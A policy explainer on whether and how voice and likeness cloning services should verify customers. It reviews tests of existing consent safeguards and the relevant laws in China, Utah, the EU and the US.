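# Customer verification duties for providers of voice and likeness cloning

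## What would it mean to verify the customers of a cloning service?

Voice cloning produces new speech in a real person's voice from a recording of that person. Likeness cloning uses samples of a real person's face or body to produce new still images or video of them. A cloning service is a hosted product, app or programming interface that does either. ElevenLabs, a leading seller, offered instant voice cloning for as little as $5 a month when Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested its product in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*.

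Both news publishers and scammers buy cloning services. In April 2026 the US senator Maggie Hassan asked four sellers (ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED) what they do to deter scammers, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). One possible remedy is customer verification, which bankers call "know your customer" or KYC. It means establishing who a customer is, and sometimes why they are buying, before or while serving them. Banks, drug distributors and sellers of ingredients for explosives have had similar duties for years. Whether their experience carries over to cloning depends on what a cloning service would be verifying, which covers several different things.

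### What cloning does and what people use it for

A voice clone generates new speech rather than editing a recording, so it can say things the speaker never said. ElevenLabs describes its process as capturing a speaker's timbre, cadence, accent and pronunciation and applying them to new speech. The software reduces a sample of the voice to a set of numbers, which steer a speech generator that reads out whatever the customer types. ZONOS3-Mini, which the San Francisco company Zyphra released in November 2026, represents a speaker with 192 numbers, according to the *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026).

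Faces can be manipulated in more ways than voices. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes face swapping, which puts one person's face into footage of another, from reenactment, which keeps a person's face but drives its expressions from someone else's performance. Lip-sync editing changes only the mouth, to fit new audio. Voice and likeness cloning are also merging into single products. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a video generator that, after one small addition and some further training, could produce speech in a voice taken from a short recording. It matched the target voices more closely than five dedicated voice-cloning systems. A rule that covered only voice companies would miss video products with this ability.

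A voice can be cloned from a sample as short as a voicemail greeting. For an instant clone, ElevenLabs accepts ten seconds of audio and recommends one to two minutes; its "professional" clone needs 30 to 180 minutes. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes cloning from three seconds of audio.

Barrington and her co-authors made instant voice clones of 220 American speakers, using only two short prompts from each, and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners. When one clip was real and the other a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. A separate group of 300 heard single clips and judged whether each was real or generated. They identified the clones correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All these listeners were hearing strangers. *Voice clones sound realistic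 but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a later listening study, raises the possibility that people who know a speaker well are harder to fool, which matters for calls that imitate a relative. However, neither study tested people who were frightened or on a bad phone line, conditions that could make clones harder to detect.

Voice cloning has substantial lawful uses. One is dubbing, and the model in *X-Voice* (2026) makes any cloned voice speak 30 languages. BeyondWords, a company that turns text into audio, offers publishers clones of their own journalists and podcast hosts. Thomas Claburn, a reporter for The Register, lists audiobook narration, customer support and speech for people who cannot speak. Steve Grobman, the chief technology officer of the security company McAfee, warns the public about cloned-voice scams, but in Axios's *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) he singled out speech for people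 who cannot speak as a powerful benefit. Someone with a disease that will take their speech can record samples early and keep talking through a device in their own voice.

That customer is also a hard case for any verification rule. In a common consent test, the speaker reads a new sentence aloud. Someone who has lost their voice and has only old home videos to offer cannot do this. Turning them away would be a false positive, the refusal or flagging of a legitimate customer, and would deny the product to the person with the strongest claim to it.

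### What the loss figures measure

The official figures quoted most often in this debate cover imposter scams and AI-related complaints. People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces US consumer protection law. These scams made up almost a third of the fraud reports the agency received. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which tallies complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, records losses of $893 million from 22,364 AI-related complaints.

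Neither figure isolates cloning. The FTC's figure covers every kind of impersonation, by text, email and social media as well as by phone. A consumer alert from the FTC (2026) attributes part of a 40% rise in reports of government imposters to fake text messages about unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice. The FBI's figure covers every use of AI that complainants mentioned, and $632 million of it, about 70%, came from investment scams. The FBI describes two uses of AI in these scams, chat software that runs thousands of conversations at once and fake celebrity videos and voices, but doesn't say how much was lost to each.

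The FBI's closest category to cloning is the distress scam, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to these scams in 2025, less than 1% of all reported AI-related losses. The true cost of cloning could be well above that. Fraudsters also use cloned voices in business email compromise, where they pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, and AI-related losses of that type exceeded $30 million. The FBI also acknowledges that many victims do not realise AI played a part.

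A victim may also make the opposite error and blame AI for what was only a good impression. Hassan's letters cite a New York man who went to prison in 2025 for taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families, and the evidence they give of cloning is the victims' own account of the calls. The FTC and FBI totals should not be added together because they overlap, as AARP, the American organisation for older people, points out.

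Money is only part of the harm. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 569 recorded incidents and 1,067 reports collected directly from Americans into categories that include lost work for voice actors and damage to reputation. One example is a high school athletic director who cloned the principal's voice to fabricate racist remarks. A case like that adds nothing to the loss statistics because no money was transferred.

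### Who stands between the model and the listener

Several parties are usually involved in making and delivering a cloned voice. A model developer trains the underlying software, and a cloning service offers it through a website or programming interface. ElevenLabs does both. A reseller may build its own product on that service. BeyondWords, for example, uses ElevenLabs' technology for all its clones. The end user makes the audio or video, and a phone carrier or social media platform delivers it to the person who hears or sees it.

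No one in this chain has all the information. The reseller knows its own customer, while the service behind it may see only the reseller's account. The service has the voice sample and the text the clone was told to speak, but it cannot track the file once the customer downloads it. A carrier sees numbers and call volumes but does not know whose voice is on the line. The end user may also be working for someone else, as in the 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden, where a political consultant paid a magician $150 to make the audio. Which of these facts are available for verification depends on who has the duty to verify.

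People can also clone a voice without using a service, by running an open model. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and run it without the developer's involvement. Model hosts such as Hugging Face store the weights and distribute them to the public. Alibaba released the Qwen3-TTS models through Hugging Face and a second host, ModelScope, under a licence that allows commercial use. ZONOS3-Mini is also on Hugging Face and runs in real time on a laptop or a smartphone. Clark and colleagues compared it with closed commercial systems in English, German, Spanish and Chinese. On recordings made outside a studio, it reproduced the speaker's voice more closely than any of the commercial systems.

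Once an open-source cloning model is on a user's own computer, there is no account to check and no seller to keep a log. A fraudster who has to change tools may not lose much quality either. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-TTS and three other cloning models on read speech, meetings, emotional speech and air-traffic control, and found that the kind of speech explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of system. Criminologists call the move from a controlled source to an uncontrolled one displacement, and it is the most serious objection to verifying the customers of cloning services. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at the American group Consumer Reports, conceded to Claburn that open-source cloning complicates matters, but thought it still worthwhile to press American companies to protect consumers better. That is reasonable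 if a good share of offenders take the easiest tool available, and evidence from the older regimes can help show whether they do.

### Four checks that people confuse

People who call for "verification" of cloning customers can mean any of four things.

An identity check establishes who the customer is, using evidence such as a passport or a payment record. Consent verification establishes that the person whose voice or face will be copied agreed to it. In a purpose check, the provider asks what the clone is for. Monitoring covers what the customer does afterwards, including the scripts, the volume, and the number of different voices on one account.

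A hypothetical customer, Martin, opens an account with his own passport and pays with his own card. He uploads forty seconds of his aunt's voice, cut from a birthday video, ticks a box stating that he has her permission, and writes that he is making a family history. Martin passes the identity check because he is who he claims to be. He would fail a real test of consent, because his aunt knows nothing about the clone. But the ticked box is only self-attestation, a customer's unverified statement that they have the right to clone, so it does not stop him. His stated purpose is plausible, and nobody can test it on the first day. A week later he has the clone ask a bank, in several different wordings, to raise the limit on transfers, and only monitoring would detect this.

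Suppose instead that the aunt is happy with the family history and records a consent statement herself, but Martin has mislaid his passport and opens the account with a neighbour's. The consent is valid and the purpose is harmless, but the service has the wrong name on file. The neighbour is a straw customer, a person who passes the identity check on behalf of someone else. If the service relied on identity alone and spotted the borrowed passport, it would refuse Martin, even though it had already accepted the thief.

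Existing products also separate consent from identity. For a professional clone, ElevenLabs has the customer record new samples and compares them with the voice in the longer recordings used to make the clone. A match is good evidence that the speaker is present and taking part, even if the company doesn't know the speaker's name. For an instant clone, the company asks the customer only to confirm that they have the right and the consent to clone the voice. In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025), Consumer Reports found that four of the six companies lacked basic safeguards and asked sellers to add a technical mechanism that confirms the speaker's consent. A company could do this without collecting passports.

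The checks also burden honest customers in different ways. Identity checks leave the service with a store of documents that thieves would want, and monitoring means that a person or software reads what customers write. Consent verification intrudes less on privacy but is awkward when the speaker is dead or is one of forty people in a documentary. Stating a purpose takes the customer almost no effort, but the statement alone verifies almost nothing.

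### What a law could oblige a service to do

A duty to verify requires the service to find out the relevant facts before or while it serves the customer, whereas a duty to keep records requires it to store what it has. Those records might include account details, samples and logs of what each clone said, so that investigators can trace a recording later. Records would not have stopped the athletic director, but they could have quickly shown where the recording came from. Their usefulness also depends on the service's checks. If a customer signed up in a neighbour's name, even a complete log would lead the police to the neighbour.

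A duty to report requires a company to tell the authorities when something looks wrong. Banks do this with suspicious activity reports, which are confidential notices of transactions that may involve crime. Reporting does not in itself stop the customer, since a bank can report a transaction and still carry it out. A duty to refuse is the strongest of these obligations because it does stop the customer, but its false positives also do the most harm, since a wrongly refused customer gets no product. It also requires a rule that companies can apply, such as "no consent, no clone." A rule like "no suspicious customers" would leave each company to guess, and a company that fears a fine will probably err toward refusing.

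Liability after harm, by contrast, prescribes nothing in advance and makes somebody pay once the damage is done. One example is the Impersonation Rule, which the FTC finalised in 2024 against people who pose as government bodies or businesses. The agency has brought a dozen actions under it and recovered over $70 million for consumers, about 2% of what people reported losing to imposters in 2025 alone. The rule is aimed at the impersonator, who may be overseas or penniless. It would not help Martin's aunt, because he impersonated her as a private person.

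A legislature could instead make the cloning service liable. A company that had to compensate the aunt for her loss would have its own reasons to test consent, and it would be free to choose the cheapest test that worked. But liability only motivates companies with assets that a court can reach. The aunt would also have to prove which company's software made the call, and she could seldom do that unless the company had been keeping records.

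## What do cloning services check today, and do the checks hold?

Most cloning services open to the public check little before making a clone, and testers have got past most of the checks that do exist. The evidence comes mainly from four investigations between May 2024 and July 2026, two by advocacy groups, one by a news outlet and one by Consumer Reports. All four tested voice cloning, so they give no direct evidence about face cloning. They also tested many of the same companies, with Speechify in all four and ElevenLabs, Descript and PlayHT in three, so the results describe a few well-known sellers much better than the rest of the market.

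### The tests of 2024

Several companies have changed their products since 2024, so tests from that year are best read as a record of how the tools worked then. In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, tested whether the six cloning tools with the most web traffic would produce fake statements by politicians. The tools were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Descript, Invideo AI and Veed. Researchers took a sample of about two minutes from a public video of each of eight politicians, including Joe Biden, Keir Starmer and Emmanuel Macron. With each tool, they tried to make each voice say five false statements, such as that the speaker had misused campaign funds or that people should not vote because of bomb threats, for a total of 240 attempts. An attempt counted as a safety failure if at least two researchers agreed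 that the clip could mislead people.

Safeguards failed in 193 of 240 attempts, or 80%, meaning the service produced a convincing clip. Another 22 attempts produced unconvincing clips because the audio was poor, not because a safeguard worked. Safeguards stopped only the other 25, all at ElevenLabs, which refused to clone the five American and British politicians. It did clone the three from the European Union, convincingly in 14 of 15 attempts. Speechify and PlayHT produced a convincing clip every time.

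The figure of 240 overstates the size of the test, because a tool that accepts a politician's voice for one statement will usually accept it for the next. The study is closer to 48 separate trials, one for each pairing of a tool and a politician. This has little effect on the main result because the gaps between the tools were wide.

A month later, Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* described reporters' attempts to clone an identifiable person's voice on eight services: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, LOVO, Veed, VoCloner, Descript and Respeecher. The reporters noted every technical hurdle an average user would meet. Many services required only an account, an audio sample and a ticked box. LOVO's terms required written consent from every identifiable person whose voice a customer cloned, but the product only asked customers to confirm that they had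 permission, and a form for the speaker's contact details was optional. Respeecher, which sells to film and games companies, was the only service that seemed to verify permission before making a clone. The reporters did not run repeated trials, and Proof News cautioned that the survey was not comprehensive.

### Two different findings of "four out of six"

In March 2025 Consumer Reports examined six free or cheap voice-cloning products, chosen to represent a range of practices. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each one, using publicly available audio, and succeeded easily with four. The organisation's director of technology policy described the results to a Senate subcommittee that May (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025).

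The study found that four of six companies (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) had no technical means of checking that the speaker consented. An overlapping group of four (Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo and Descript) asked new customers for nothing beyond a name, an email address or both. The table shows both findings, along with the prices for making a clone at the time, as given in NBC News' *AI can steal your voice*.

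| Service | Technical check of the speaker's consent | What the customer had to provide | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | None | More than a name and email | $5 |
| Speechify | None | Name, email or both | Free |
| Lovo | None | Name, email or both | Free |
| PlayHT | None | Name, email or both | Free |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Name, email or both | Free |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | More than a name and email | $1 |

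Only the two services that charged money asked for more than a name and email. The services with weak identity checks were not all the same as those with weak consent checks, which matters for policy. A law requiring only identity checks would have let ElevenLabs keep accepting a ticked box as evidence of consent, as long as it identified its customers. Descript could have kept its anonymous accounts under a law requiring only consent checks.

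Consumer Reports did not draw a random sample and tried only one person's voice, so "four out of six" does not estimate the share of the market without safeguards. The other two companies, Descript and Resemble AI, had a consent check. Resemble AI made customers record in real time instead of uploading a file, but NBC News reported that the researchers got past this by playing a recording from a computer. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* therefore put the number of services with easily bypassed safeguards at five of the six, all but Descript.

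### The complaint about Speechify

The most detailed and most recent allegations about a single company concern Speechify. On 27 July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026), a US consumer group, announced that it had filed a complaint about the company, prepared by law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, with the FTC and state attorneys general. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) argues that Speechify's weak safeguards are unfair and deceptive practices. It describes tests on free and paid versions of both Speechify's ordinary app, which reads text aloud, and Speechify Studio, where plans that include cloning start at $19 a month.

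According to the complaint, both products required only an email address to open an account. Before making a clone, Studio showed a script for the speaker to read, then asked the customer to declare in a box that they had a right to the voice. The testers played a pre-recorded clip that did not match the script, and Studio accepted it. They cloned the voices of one private person and one public figure. They also made a clone from a speech by Biden and had it repeat the message of the 2024 robocall that told New Hampshire voters to stay home.

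The testers then typed in scripts from known scams, including a fake delivery charge, a boss's request for gift cards and a grandchild's plea for bail money. Both stock and cloned voices read them out, and according to the complaint, nothing triggered a warning. A voice made in Studio also worked in the free version of the ordinary app, which weakened the paid subscription as a barrier. Speechify's terms forbid deceptive clones made without the speaker's consent, but its published answers to customers' questions advertised the ability to "clone anyone's voice in seconds."

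These are allegations from a group that wants regulators to act. The complaint doesn't give the number of attempts the testers made, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. But a regulator could easily reproduce its central findings, and they fit the Speechify results from the two earlier tests that published results by company. Consumer Reports had recorded only self-attestation there in 2025. If both accounts are right, Speechify added a script to its cloning process in the meantime, but no software to compare the recording with it.

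### How each safeguard works, and where it gives way

The most common safeguard is still a tick-box declaration by the customer. A false declaration gives the company grounds to close the account, but Martin's case showed that the box does not stop a customer who is willing to lie. Studio also had the customer type a name beside the box, but the Consumer Federation of America says a user could invent a different name for every voice. Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, told Proof News that services should instead establish whose voice a file contains before they accept it.

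**Scripted recordings.** Some services give the speaker a sentence to read, then use software to transcribe the recording and compare it with the text. A scammer who has only a clip from social media will not have the right words. Descript and Veed both used this check in 2024, but it did not establish that a living person was speaking. Proof News passed it with synthetic speech from a rival tool.

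Veed's co-founder, Sabba Keynejad, called this unrealistic, since anyone who could do it would already have the clone they wanted. He has a point that Veed itself would add little harm in that case, but a second service may offer better audio, video or a different language. His argument also implies that a scripted check at one company protects little while other companies have none. Keynejad concluded that the rest of the industry should tighten its checks.

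Speechify has since built a stricter version for its programming interface, which other businesses use to build on its technology. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains the process. The business requests a "challenge" in the speaker's name, and Speechify returns a phrase that expires quickly and works only once. The speaker reads the phrase aloud. Speechify transcribes the recording, checks the words against the phrase, checks that the speaker is the person in the voice sample, and keeps the recording as evidence of consent. Under the older method, a business only had to send the speaker's name and email address. Speechify switched that method off for everyone on 23 September 2026, giving less than its usual twelve months' notice because it considered unchecked cloning "a safety liability."

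The change came two months after the complaint, though Speechify does not link the two. It is an improvement because it ties consent to a particular voice and moment. However, it does not affect existing clones, and the guide covers the programming interface, whereas the complaint was about Studio and the reading app. More generally, a good enough clone from another tool can defeat this method because it has the right voice and can read any phrase, so the service must also be able to recognise synthetic speech.

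A live recording is meant to show that the speaker is present, but a customer can play recorded speech into the microphone through a loudspeaker. Consumer Reports got past Resemble AI's check this way. For professional clones, ElevenLabs also requires a voice comparison, which *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* calls Voice Captcha. Anyone who wants a professional clone of somebody else must have that person make and verify it on their own account and then share it, according to a guide by the software company Fora Soft (2026). The customer who makes the clone is therefore the person cloned, so one test covers both.

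ElevenLabs applies its strongest check to professional clones, which need so much source audio that they are of little use to a fraudster trying to fake thirty seconds of a frightened grandchild's voice. For instant clones, it only requires users to tick a box.

**Blocked lists.** Unlike a consent check, a blocked list refuses particular voices whoever the customer is. The service compares a sample with the voices on the list and rejects a match. In 2024 ElevenLabs' tool refused every listed politician and cloned the unlisted ones. At the time, its "no-go voices" covered only candidates in American and British national elections. Veed told Proof News that it had begun to block well-known politicians and celebrities too. In April 2026 ElevenLabs said it blocked the cloning of celebrities and public figures, a broader description than it gave in 2024. Blocked lists don't protect the relatives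 whose voices scammers imitate in distress calls, or the school principal whose athletic director faked a recording of him, because nobody has a reason to list them in advance.

A cloning service that takes card payments gets a link to a real person without seeing a passport, because a bank has normally established who the cardholder is. The link helps investigators trace a recording afterwards, and card payment is among the measures that Consumer Reports recommends. It does less to keep people out, because the card may belong to someone else and the price is trivial beside the proceeds of a successful scam. Fora Soft puts the cheapest ElevenLabs plan with cloning at $6 a month in November 2026. Free trials and faulty paywalls weaken the check further. TechRadar's *I cloned my voice in seconds using a free AI app*, published in March 2025, describes an app from Play.ht that charged $5.99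 a week after three free days. The reporter cloned a voice without starting the trial.

**Application-only access.** In 2024, Respeecher required prospective customers to fill in a form stating the purpose of the clone and whose voice it would use, and to provide a signed agreement giving permission. Anna Bulakh, its head of ethics, said the company deliberately kept people in the process. Unlike a tick-box, staff can ask follow-up questions and notice an implausible story. But they still depend on the documents applicants send, and an applicant can forge an agreement. None of the four investigations tried this, which partly explains the good reputation of application-only access.

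Manual approval is the hardest safeguard to offer cheaply. Respeecher warned that a custom voice might be costly, which a film studio could afford more easily than a person who is losing their speech. According to Speechify's *Platform release notes*, customers need the company's approval to clone a voice on its Simba 3.2 model but can use cloned voices on Simba 3.0 without asking. A customer refused approval for Simba 3.2 could therefore use a cloned voice on Simba 3.0 instead, so the approval controls access to one model rather than to cloning.

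Some services also monitor or restrict what customers do after they open an account. ElevenLabs told Axios that it uses automated and human reviews to find violations. In the 2024 test, Invideo AI at first refused to generate the bomb-threat statement in two politicians' voices, but it accepted the identical request on a second try. Such inconsistency is hard for a company to spot from its own records, because the refusal makes the check appear to work. The complaint about Speechify cites a privacy policy that says employees do not monitor what users create.

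Checks on a programming interface also do not reach a reseller's customers. Speechify now refuses cloning requests from some jurisdictions, but according to its release note, it judges location by the server that sends the request. If a reseller runs its servers in a permitted country, Speechify's check does not reveal where the reseller's customers are, so the reseller would have to check that itself.

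### Senator Hassan's questions and the figures nobody publishes

Outside testers can show that a check fails, but only the companies can say how often customers encounter one. In letters of April 2026, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Hassan asked each of the four sellers ten main questions. Several concerned consent, including whether the customer must record the speaker in real time, whether the recording follows a unique script, and how the company verifies that the recording is authentic. Others covered whether the company blocks phrases common in scams, stops users from posing as bank or government officials, protects children's voices, requires customers to explain their purpose, and can recognise or watermark its own audio. Hassan also asked when the companies report users to the police and whether their contracts specify who is liable for misuse.

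The letters criticise companies for learning little about who their customers are, yet none of their ten questions is directly about how a company verifies identity. The closest is about how it keeps banned users from returning. This is a useful test of an identity check, because a banned user can easily open another account if the service requires only an email address.

Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) includes what seems to be the only public response, from ElevenLabs, which said it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards" and mentioned its blocked voices and its reviews. LOVO, Speechify and VEED did not immediately reply to Axios, and none of the four companies appears to have published an answer to Hassan. Her list of recipients left out other sellers, such as Google, whose *Cloud TTS release notes* list voice cloning as a function of its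 cloud platform.

Hassan had asked each company for numbers as well as descriptions. She wanted to know how many users it had banned for scams, how many had tried to clone a voice without consent, and how many of those attempts it had caught before the clone was made and how many only afterwards. She also asked how many people had tried to clone a blocked public figure, how many of those attempts the company had stopped in real time, and how often it estimated its blocking succeeded. No cloning company appears to have published any of these figures.

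It would be especially useful to know how many attempts at misuse each company catches before a clone exists and how many it catches after. A company that catches most of them beforehand has checks that work, whereas one that catches them later is mostly closing accounts whose owners may already have downloaded the audio. Ban counts would be harder to interpret, because a high number could mean that a company is vigilant or that it attracts many fraudsters, and a low number could mean that it rarely looks.

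Even complete answers from a company would omit the clones it never noticed, so it would probably overestimate how often its checks work. Testers can help correct this because they know how many forbidden clones they tried to make and can count the ones that got through. But their attempts don't show how many real customers are trying the same thing.

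## What does the law already require of cloning providers?

A legislature can require a cloning provider to verify the customer's identity, verify the consent of the person cloned, label the output, remove a clone after a complaint, or pay for the harm a clone causes. Most laws and bills aimed at cloning and deepfakes rely on labels, removal and payment. China has required services to verify identity since 2023, and Utah will require verified consent for sexual images from January 2027. No federal statute in the United States requires cloning services to verify identity or consent.

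| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Main duty | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's deep synthesis provisions | In force since January 2023 | Verify users' identity, prompt them to obtain consent, label | Cloning services |
| China's digital human measures | Draft | Label, respect consent | Services offering digital humans |
| Utah's HB 276 | Enacted, effective January 2027 | Verify consent for sexual images, remove, label | Image generators, platforms, large AI companies |
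| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Enacted, original start date August 2026 | Label | Providers and professional users |
| Take It Down Act (US) | In force | Remove sexual images on request | Platforms |
| NO FAKES Act (US) | Bill, blocked on the Senate floor | Remove on notice, pay damages | Publishers of clones, platforms, makers of some tools |
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | In force since July 2024 | Pay damages | Publishers of clones, makers of some tools |

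### China's identity rule

China's deep synthesis provisions come closest to the customer checks that banks perform. They apply to software that generates speech, music, images, text or virtual people. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun, lists AI dubbing tools and short-video platforms as examples of what the provisions may cover. Article 9 requires a service to verify each user's real identity, for example through a mobile phone number, an identity card number or the state's online identity system. The service may not let unverified users publish through it.

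A phone number is enough to identify a customer in China because carriers there register numbers to named people. The same check would not identify customers in a country with anonymous prepaid numbers.

Article 14 requires a provider whose tools edit faces or voices to prompt its users to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent, meaning agreement to this particular use. This is much weaker than a consent check. In China, Martin would have to authenticate himself before publishing anything, and the app would tell him to get his aunt's consent, but Article 14 would not oblige the company to find out whether he had.

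The provisions also require services to screen what users type and what the software produces, to label imitated voices conspicuously, and to keep logs. Together with the identity rule, these requirements should let the police trace a recording made on a compliant service to a named account.

Chinese regulators enforce the country's rules on AI, but their published figures don't show how many services had skipped identity checks or whether impersonation became rarer. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began a campaign against the misuse of AI, including products that cloned people's voices or faces without authorisation. That June the agency reported action against more than 3,500 AI products and the removal of about 960,000 items of content. These totals also include apps that "undress" people in photographs and chatbots that had not registered.

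Chinese courts can also award damages for voice cloning. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, to a voice actor whose audiobook recordings were used to build a text-to-speech product. A company that held the copyright in the recordings had supplied them to the software developer. The court found that copyright in a recording does not include the right to clone the speaker's voice.

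On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on "digital virtual humans", such as the computer-generated presenters who sell goods in live video. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the draft is expected to require prominent labels throughout a digital human's use, and using a real person's face or voice may require consent. The draft would also require security assessments and algorithm filings with the government, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*.

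The draft may not cover voice clones used in phone scams. According to 黄's *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, the draft defines a digital virtual human as a virtual figure that simulates human appearance and has features such as a voice or personality. A cloned voice with no body doesn't seem to meet that definition, so the 2023 provisions would remain the main rules for it. The consultation closed on 6 May, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) lists the draft as still under consideration. China's rules for AI companions address a different problem. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes them as aimed at services that offer continuing emotional interaction.

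### Verified consent in Utah

Utah's HB 276, which the governor signed on 24 March 2026, requires the company that makes the software to verify consent. One of its two laws, the Digital Voyeurism Prevention Act, forbids AI "generation services" to create and distribute fake sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's verified, specific consent. Victims can sue for damages, and platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid complaint. This account comes from the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker, whose AI-generated summary had not been reviewed by staff.

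The Act also has safe harbours, which let a service claim protection from liability if it adopts the required policies, safeguards and takedown procedures. A lawsuit must state specific supporting facts or the court will dismiss it. The strength of the consent rule will therefore depend heavily on how demanding the safeguards are. If a company can qualify with a weak procedure, the victim of a forged consent form may be able to sue only the forger.

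Utah's rule covers only sexual images of real people, which makes strict consent checks easier to justify. Refusing to make such an image rarely harms a legitimate customer, whereas refusing to clone a voice can harm someone who can no longer speak. Utah's rule doesn't affect that customer, but it also doesn't cover a scam call that imitates a grandchild's voice.

### Labels, and removal after a complaint

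The second law in HB 276 concerns provenance data, which is embedded in a file to show where the file came from. AI companies with more than a million monthly users must embed the origin and time of creation in the images, video and audio they generate. Large platforms must detect the data and let users see it. The state can seek fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

The European Union also relies on labels. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images or video to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. People who use such systems professionally must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. Neither duty requires checking who the customer is or whether the person cloned agreed. European data protection law comes closer to requiring consent, since a recording of an identifiable person is personal data. A company needs a legal ground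 to process that data, but consent is only one of six possible grounds.

Labels help newsrooms and platforms that check for them, but they do little for someone who hears a cloned voice over the phone and cannot inspect the file. Removal works only on clones that stay online. By the time anyone complains about a fraudulent call, there may be nothing to take down.

Removal works better for sexual images, since they can keep circulating for years. The federal Take It Down Act became law in May 2025. As the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’* explained while the Act was still a bill, it makes publishing non-consensual sexual images a crime, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to run a complaint and removal system. Platforms have 48 hours to act on a valid request. The Act does not require the service that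 made the image to check anything first.

### The NO FAKES Act and tools "primarily designed" for copying someone

The most ambitious federal proposal is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, or NO FAKES Act (S. 4591). Its sponsors introduced the current version in May 2026. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts it as the fourth in about three years. The bill would give everyone, famous or not, a property right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A living person could license that right for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document describing the intended uses. Anyone who knowingly published an unauthorised replica could owe damages.

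The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as the Judiciary Committee reported it in June, would make toolmakers liable only in limited circumstances. It would cover a product or service "primarily designed" to produce replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation, a product with little other commercial use, or one that its seller promotes for that purpose. American copyright law has a similar test for devices that break copy protection.

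The phrase "specifically identified" would exclude most cloning services. An ordinary cloning feature copies whichever voice the customer uploads, so a claimant would struggle to show that it was designed to copy a particular person. A tool that offered one singer's voice without permission would fit the test much better. The Consumer Federation of America says that Speechify distributes a "Barack Obama Voice Simulator" and that the Federation found no evidence of consent or a licence. If that is right, such a product would be more exposed to liability under the bill than Speechify's general cloning feature.

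The bill's safe harbour for tools confirms this reading. A company that supplies a tool that can make replicas would not be liable for what customers publish with it, unless the tool falls into a forbidden category. Even then, the company would generally be liable only if it had actual knowledge or wilfully avoided it. A general cloning service could therefore accept a ticked box from every customer and probably keep its protection.

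The bill would not require services to know their customers either. A person whose voice someone had copied could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering an online service to identify the suspected offender. But the service would have to disclose this information only "to the extent that information is available", so the victim would get just an email address if the service had collected nothing else.

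Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) presents the bill partly as a defence against scammers, but the bill's liability provision covers public display, distribution, transmission or communication. A cloned voice played to one bank clerk is probably not public, so Martin's aunt would probably have no claim under the bill for the call he made.

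### Notice, fingerprints and the free-speech dispute

The bill gives most of its detailed instructions to platforms. If someone sent a platform a signed notice of an unauthorised replica, the platform would have to remove the material as soon as feasible to keep its safe harbour. Sites built around users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that match the replica's "digital fingerprint", an identifier computed from the file. The bill defines a fingerprint narrowly, so that a match is almost certainly the same material. Matching should therefore catch someone who re-uploads the same fake song, but not someone who uses the same cloned voice to make a new one.

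Under the bill, a platform could owe up to $750,000 for each fake work if it made no good-faith effort to comply, compared with $25,000 if it did. Ordinary users would owe $5,000 per work, or the victim's actual losses plus the offender's profits if that came to more. A disclaimer that the clone was AI-generated would not be a defence. News, documentary, commentary and parody would be exempt, with limits, unless the replica was sexually explicit.

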